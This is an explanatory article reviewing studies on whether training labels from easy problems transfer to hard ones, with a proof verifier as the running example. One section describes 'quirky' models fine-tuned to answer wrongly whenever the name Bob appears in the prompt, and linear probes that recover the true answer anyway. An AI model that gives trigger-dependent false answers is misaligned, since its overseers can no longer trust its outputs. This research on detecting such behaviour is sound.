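| Questions and measure of difficulty | Gap recovered, examples in prompt | Gap recovered, linear head |
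|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 97% | 110% |
| ARC, expert rating | 98% | 121% |
| ARC, type of thinking required | 100% | 98% |
| MMLU, high school or college | 98% | 69% |
| StrategyQA, number of facts | 72% | 61% |
| GSM8K, number of steps | 80% | – |

The last column is more direct evidence about representations, because training a linear head cannot change them. Each vector had 16,384 numbers, half from the middle layer and half from the last, and the head learned its weights from only 160 questions. Easy labels worked about as well as hard ones on ARC but clearly less well on MMLU and StrategyQA, so the often-quoted range of 70% to 100% describes examples in the prompt better than it describes linear heads.

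Some of these figures are very uncertain. When the examples are given in the prompt, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points for ARC by school grade, but ±59 for MMLU and ±93 for StrategyQA. The StrategyQA result is consistent with no recovery. The ratio is unstable when hard labels add only a few points.

A high ratio can also accompany low accuracy. Easy examples provided most of the available benefit on the hard GSM8K problems, but Llama-2 70B still got only 23.7% right with them, compared with 28.2% with hard examples.

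The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On the college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

Easy labels can still be the better use of a labeling budget. Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, and trained linear heads on the number of each that the same budget would buy. The easy labels gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also did better on MMLU when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

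### Teaching or eliciting

Llama-2 70B already got 48.3% of the college questions right without any labels, when guessing would give 25%. Perhaps the easy examples taught it nothing about science and only prompted it to use what it had learned in pretraining. The GSM8K results are strong evidence for this explanation. Eight worked problems are too few to teach arithmetic, yet accuracy across problems of all difficulties rose from 4.8% with no examples to 45.8% with eight easy ones.

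Hase and colleagues largely agree. They suggest that easy examples may lead a model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness that is the same at every difficulty, and they don't claim to have taught the models new skills. But they reject the stronger objection that the examples only show the model what format to answer in. They tested it with prompts that put trivial questions, such as what people use to wash dishes, in the right format.

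| Accuracy on hard questions | No examples | Trivial | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, MMLU | 48.8% | 52.7% | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral, MMLU | 48.6% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Llama-2 70B, StrategyQA | 60.9% | 65.3% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Mixtral, StrategyQA | 57.8% | 63.8% | 66.9% | 65.6% |

Easy examples did best in every row, and their lead over the other prompts was statistically significant in three of the four. So format doesn't explain the whole gain. But trivial questions alone produced between 55% and 75% of the gain from easy ones. The trivial questions also came with correct answers, so they too might have led the model to answer truthfully. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of format.

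If easy labels mostly elicit knowledge, pretraining has already made the representations of right and wrong answers differ, and the labels are only needed to pick out which difference to use. That would explain how 160 labels can set 16,384 weights. It would also mean that the method stops working where the pretrained model represents right and wrong answers the same way. For example, if nothing in the verifier's vector changes when a proof misuses an obscure theorem, labels from school problems can't help detect the error.

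The models may also have seen some of the hard questions before. Hase and colleagues could not check whether the test questions had appeared in pretraining, and Qwen-72B seems to have been trained on StrategyQA, where easy examples raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 85.1%. If it had seen the hard answers, it was not relying on easy labels alone. The verifier would not have that help, because its developers will want it to judge proofs that nobody has graded.

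### Ten levels of difficulty

A later study found much less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models perform, leaving human opinion out. They used item response theory, which examiners use to compare the questions in standardized tests. In its simplest form,

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

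where θ is the ability of the model and β is the difficulty of the question. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. The researchers collected the published answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and found the abilities and difficulties that fitted them best.

They then divided each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned a model on one bin and measured how much its accuracy changed on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

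The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins grew, and fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest bin improved on the neighbouring bins, but the benefit was gone by the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy was no more reliable. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones.

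On ARC, training on almost any difficulty bin had almost no effect, but on GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulties, while the Llama models mostly didn't.

### Why the two studies differ

Kordi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how difficulty is measured. Human measures agreed poorly with theirs. The best matches were answer length in MATH, with a rank correlation of 0.56, and the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, with 0.49. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08. Questions from each school grade were spread roughly evenly over the ten bins. A set that people call hard therefore contains many questions that are easy for models, and training on "easy" questions may already cover a good part of that set.

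This can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also used models to measure difficulty, calling a question hard if several models with about 7 billion parameters gave its correct answer a low probability. From the accuracies they report, easy labels still recovered about 79% to 84% of the gap on ARC, 70% on StrategyQA and all of it on MMLU. But their easy and hard groups were broad, each covering about 30% of the range, so the groups were closer together in difficulty than the two ends of Kordi and colleagues' scale.

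The studies also address different questions. Hase and colleagues ask whether easy labels are as good as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues ask whether easy labels improve on no training. Easy labels can do well on either question and badly on the other. If hard labels add nothing to accuracy, as seems nearly true on ARC in the later study, easy labels can be just as good and still useless. Kordi and colleagues left out the results for training and testing on the same bin, so their figures contain no exact equivalent of hard supervision.

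They also started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so there was probably less left to elicit. Hase and colleagues used Llama-2 70B in their main experiments, a base model that had only learned to predict text. Some questions may also have landed in the hardest bin because their answer keys are wrong, so that even good models' correct answers would be marked wrong. Sound training would not raise accuracy on those questions.

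The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap between training and test problems grows. Labels on easy problems seem good for drawing out abilities a model already has across a moderate gap, but there is little evidence that they help much with the questions models find hardest.

The verifier's developers have to consider both human difficulty, which determines which solutions teachers can label, and model difficulty, which probably matters more for transfer. A proof that takes a referee a week might be routine for the model, or a short school solution might contain a trick the model can't follow. Earlier work reviewed by Kordi and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on easy problems to score answers could generalize to harder ones even where models trained to write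 answers did not.

Neither study shows whether easy and hard vectors overlap. Transfer would fall as the difficulty gap widened if the vectors moved apart, but also if the model had no relevant knowledge to elicit for hard problems. The ten bins would allow a direct test. Each benchmark gives 90 pairs of different training and test bins, so researchers could measure the MMD between the activations in each pair and see whether it predicts the change in accuracy.

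### Probes on models that answer falsely

A probe is a head that researchers train on a frozen network to find out what its activations contain. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) uses probes to test whether a model's activations still indicate the right answer when its output is wrong.

The researchers built "quirky" models by fine-tuning ordinary ones to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, the model had to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high, so it would accept 12 + 25 = 47 and reject 12 + 25 = 37. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

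In the hardest test, the researchers trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. Questions with larger numbers counted as harder. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would follow Bob's mistakes, and one that had learned something specific to easy questions would fail on the hard ones.

The best probe trained on easy questions reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on Bob's own answers reached 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, so the easy-question probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%. When the researchers changed the difficulty but kept Alice in the prompts, performance fell slightly.

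Results varied widely across the datasets in the average. The same kind of probe recovered 88% of the gap in multiplication and 81% in addition, but 49% in subtraction and 40% on SciQ, a set of science questions. The percentages are meaningless for two datasets, because fine-tuning hardly taught the model Bob's mistakes and so left almost no gap to recover.

The layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers tended to track the right answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance, measured on the same kind of data the probe was trained on. The verifier's developers could apply this rule using only school labels.

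Two of the methods did worse on the hard questions when they were trained on more unlabelled data, even though that data included those questions. These methods look for a direction that separates statements from their negations, and use labels only to decide which end means "true". When trained on easy questions in Alice's prompts, each recovered 54% of the gap. When trained on all the questions, including the hard ones in Bob's prompts, they recovered 15% and 36%.

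This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, because one direction in the activations separates right from wrong answers at both levels of difficulty. But the fine-tuning had deliberately put correct answers into the models, and no source will give the verifier correct verdicts on research proofs. Bob's mistakes also followed a simple rule and depended on a single word, which may make them easier to separate from the truth than a model's genuine mistakes.

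Mallen and colleagues also measured distance indirectly, using probe outputs. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs from every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far other questions lay from it. Using this distance alone, they could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95, so Alice's hard questions usually lay closer to her easy ones than Bob's hard questions did. Alice's hard questions may still have fallen outside the region of her easy ones. The researchers warn that it may be difficult to set a threshold that treats truthful hard questions as normal when the reference contains only easy ones.

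### Difficulty is visible inside the model

Other probes predict a problem's difficulty. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) took about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, each with a difficulty score based on how many people had solved it. They translated the problems into 20 other languages, recorded a model's activations at the last token of each prompt, and trained linear probes to predict the scores.

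For Llama-3.1 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on new problems averaged 0.82 in the language of training and 0.78 in other languages. Civelli and colleagues build on Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), who found the same kind of difficulty signal in English. According to Civelli and colleagues, Lugoloobi and Russell also reduced a model's fabrications by pushing its activations along the difficulty direction, which suggests that the signal affects the output. The multilingual study tested only whether the signal is present.

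If the predictions and scores had a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.82 would let a classifier based on this probe tell the hardest quarter of the problems from the easiest quarter with about 95% accuracy. The total variation distance between the two sets of vectors would then be at least about 0.9, so these representations are far from domain-invariant with respect to difficulty.

Containment could still hold, since a classifier can succeed even when the easy data covers every hard vector. A linear head may also work without containment, as long as the direction that carries the answer is the same for easy and hard problems. Results across languages are an encouraging parallel. A probe trained on problems in one language ranked problems in another almost as well, provided it used a suitable layer. The best layer for this was around the 16th of 32. Near the 30th, where probes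 did best in their own language, switching to another language lowered the correlation by 0.18. Probes for truth in the quirky models also transferred better when they used middle layers rather than late ones.

Even when the answer direction is shared, visible difficulty can mislead the verifier. Suppose two numbers in its vector matter, one for soundness and one for difficulty, each with a standard deviation of 1. Among school solutions, soundness averages 1 for correct solutions and −1 for incorrect ones. Students make more mistakes on harder problems, so difficulty averages −0.25 for correct solutions and 0.25 for incorrect ones. If half the solutions are correct, the best linear head is

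score = 2 × soundness − 0.5 × difficulty

and it accepts any solution with a score above zero. The small negative weight is sensible, because difficulty is weak evidence of a mistake.

Suppose that research proofs have the same soundness values as school solutions but an average difficulty of 6. Every score then falls by about 3, and the head accepts only 31% of the correct research proofs, compared with 85% of the correct school solutions. But it still ranks research proofs almost as well as school solutions, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.93, because the scores of correct and incorrect proofs fall by about the same amount.

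Neither of the main experiments on easy labels would fully expose this problem. An AUC depends only on how the hard examples are ranked. In the multiple-choice tests of Hase and colleagues, the linear head compared answers to the same question, so anything the question's difficulty added equally to their scores cancelled out. The same happens when a verifier picks the best of 16 candidate proofs. But a verifier that has to accept or reject a single proof needs a threshold, and its developers would need some referee verdicts, or a good estimate of the share of correct proofs, to choose a new one. Feature alignment would make the difficulty number's distribution more similar across the two piles, but it would do the same to soundness, which forces errors when fewer research proofs are correct.

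### Learning a hard pattern from weak labels

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, use the word "overlap" in a different sense. They study strong models trained on new data labeled by a weaker model. The strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak one, and they attribute this to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which either model can use, and a hard pattern, which only the strong model can use. They call the share of such examples in the data the overlap density.

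In the verifier example, a small model recognizes arithmetic slips but not missing justifications. It labels a proof with both flaws "incorrect" because of the slip. A larger model trained on enough of these labeled proofs could learn to associate missing justifications with "incorrect" too, and then reject proofs whose only flaw is a missing justification.

In their simplified account, each example is a vector with an easy part and a hard part, and a part is zero when its pattern is absent. Nobody can observe this division directly, so Shin and colleagues estimate it in two steps:

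1. They sort the examples by the weak model's confidence and look for a break in the sequence. The examples below the break count as hard-only, because a model that finds no pattern it can use should be unsure.
2. For each remaining example, they compute the inner product with every hard-only example and keep the largest absolute value. After looking for another break, they count the examples above it as overlap points and the rest as easy-only.

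For example, let an easy-only vector be (2, 0), an overlap vector (2, 1.5) and a hard-only vector (0, 1.5). The hard-only vector's inner product is 0 with the easy-only vector and 2.25 with the overlap vector. Noise makes easy-only and overlap vectors harder to separate, and the difficulty grows with the number of dimensions.

Shin and colleagues also prove a bound for the hard-only points. In simplified form, for each class,

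strong model's error ≤ D + ε − 2cε(1 − A − R)

where ε is the weak model's error on hard-only points and D is how often the two models disagree there. A is how often they disagree on overlap points that the weak model labelled correctly, and R is the share of those points where the strong model's answer changes too easily under small changes to the input. The constant c measures how well the correctly labelled overlap points connect, through such small changes, to the hard-only points with wrong labels. With ε = 0.4, D = 0.3 and A = R = 0.05, the bound is 12.4% if c = 0.8, far below the weak model's 40%. If c = 0.2, it is 55.6% and guarantees no improvement.

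The bound doesn't guarantee that the strong model learns the hard pattern. By assumption, the weak model's labels depend only on the easy part of the input, so a strong model could fit them perfectly by copying the weak model, including its mistakes. Its error on hard-only points would then be exactly ε. Whether the strong model copies the weak model or improves on it depends on which patterns its representation makes easy to learn.

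In the main experiments, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the data and Llama-3 8B learned from the labels through a linear head, on 19 datasets. The researchers varied the share of detected overlap points in the training set from 0% to 100%, and Llama's accuracy generally rose with that share. On some datasets Llama stayed less accurate than Qwen because there were too few overlap points or the detection was too noisy. On others it roughly matched Qwen, and on the most favourable it approached the accuracy of a model trained on true labels.

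These results fit the theory, but part of them has a simpler explanation in the detection method. It picks overlap points from examples the weak model is confident about, and those probably have more accurate labels. A larger share of overlap points may therefore help partly because it means fewer wrong labels. An experiment with artificial data is more convincing. The researchers kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap points five at a time, and most of the improvement over the weak model came on hard-only test points.

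Overlap density and support overlap require different things of the data. Suppose the training set contains only the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 1.5) and their negatives, with the positive vectors labelled "correct". Every training example is at least 2 units from the hard-only vector (0, 1.5), so the supports don't overlap. A linear head that has learned a positive weight for the second number still classifies that vector correctly. Conversely, a training set full of hard-only examples with random labels covers every hard vector, but its overlap density is zero and the head learns nothing about those vectors from it.

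The verifier would also break Shin and colleagues' assumption that the weak model has low confidence on hard-only examples. Because it checks only arithmetic, it would accept with high confidence a proof whose arithmetic is correct but whose main step is missing. The detection method would not identify such a proof as hard-only, and the verifier's label would train the larger model to accept missing justifications. If nine out of ten proofs with a missing justification have no arithmetic errors, nine out of ten of the labels on those proofs are wrong.

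### When the notation changes too

School solutions and research proofs differ in format as well as difficulty, and language models can do surprisingly badly when the format changes. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, using planning problems. "Representation" in their title means the notation a problem is written in, not a vector inside the model.

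In each problem, the model must find the shortest time needed to finish a set of tasks, some of which can run in parallel. If boiling water takes 10 minutes, chopping vegetables takes 5, and cooking takes 15 after both are done, the answer is 25 minutes. The same kinds of problem appear in ordinary language, as graphs and as computer code. All three versions require finding the longest path through the tasks, so a model that had learned the procedure in one notation should have been able to use it in the others.

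Models trained on graphs or code became good at them but did not reliably improve on the problems in ordinary language. When a problem was in words, one model trained only on graphs simply added up all the times, which would give 30 minutes for the meal. Larger models and models from other families showed the same pattern.

A small Qwen model trained with 40 steps of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the test problems in ordinary language. It solved 69.8% with all 80 steps on ordinary language and 43.1% with the two stages reversed.

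Lin, Hofmann and colleagues compared transfer across notations with transfer across difficulty. Training on easy problems alone could help with hard ones in the same notation, but transfer to a new notation worked better when the training data mixed both notations. Hase and colleagues' favourable results come mostly from the easier case, where training and test questions have a similar format. A verifier trained on school solutions would have to handle harder problems and a new notation at the same time.

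The developers could collect correct labels for hard proofs written in Lean without referees, but the result also suggests that a verifier trained only on those proofs might learn little that carries over to proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The two-stage experiments suggest training on Lean proofs first and then on marked school solutions. This may work less well for proofs than for planning problems, because a planning problem translates exactly between notations, while a prose proof often leaves out steps that its Lean version has to include.
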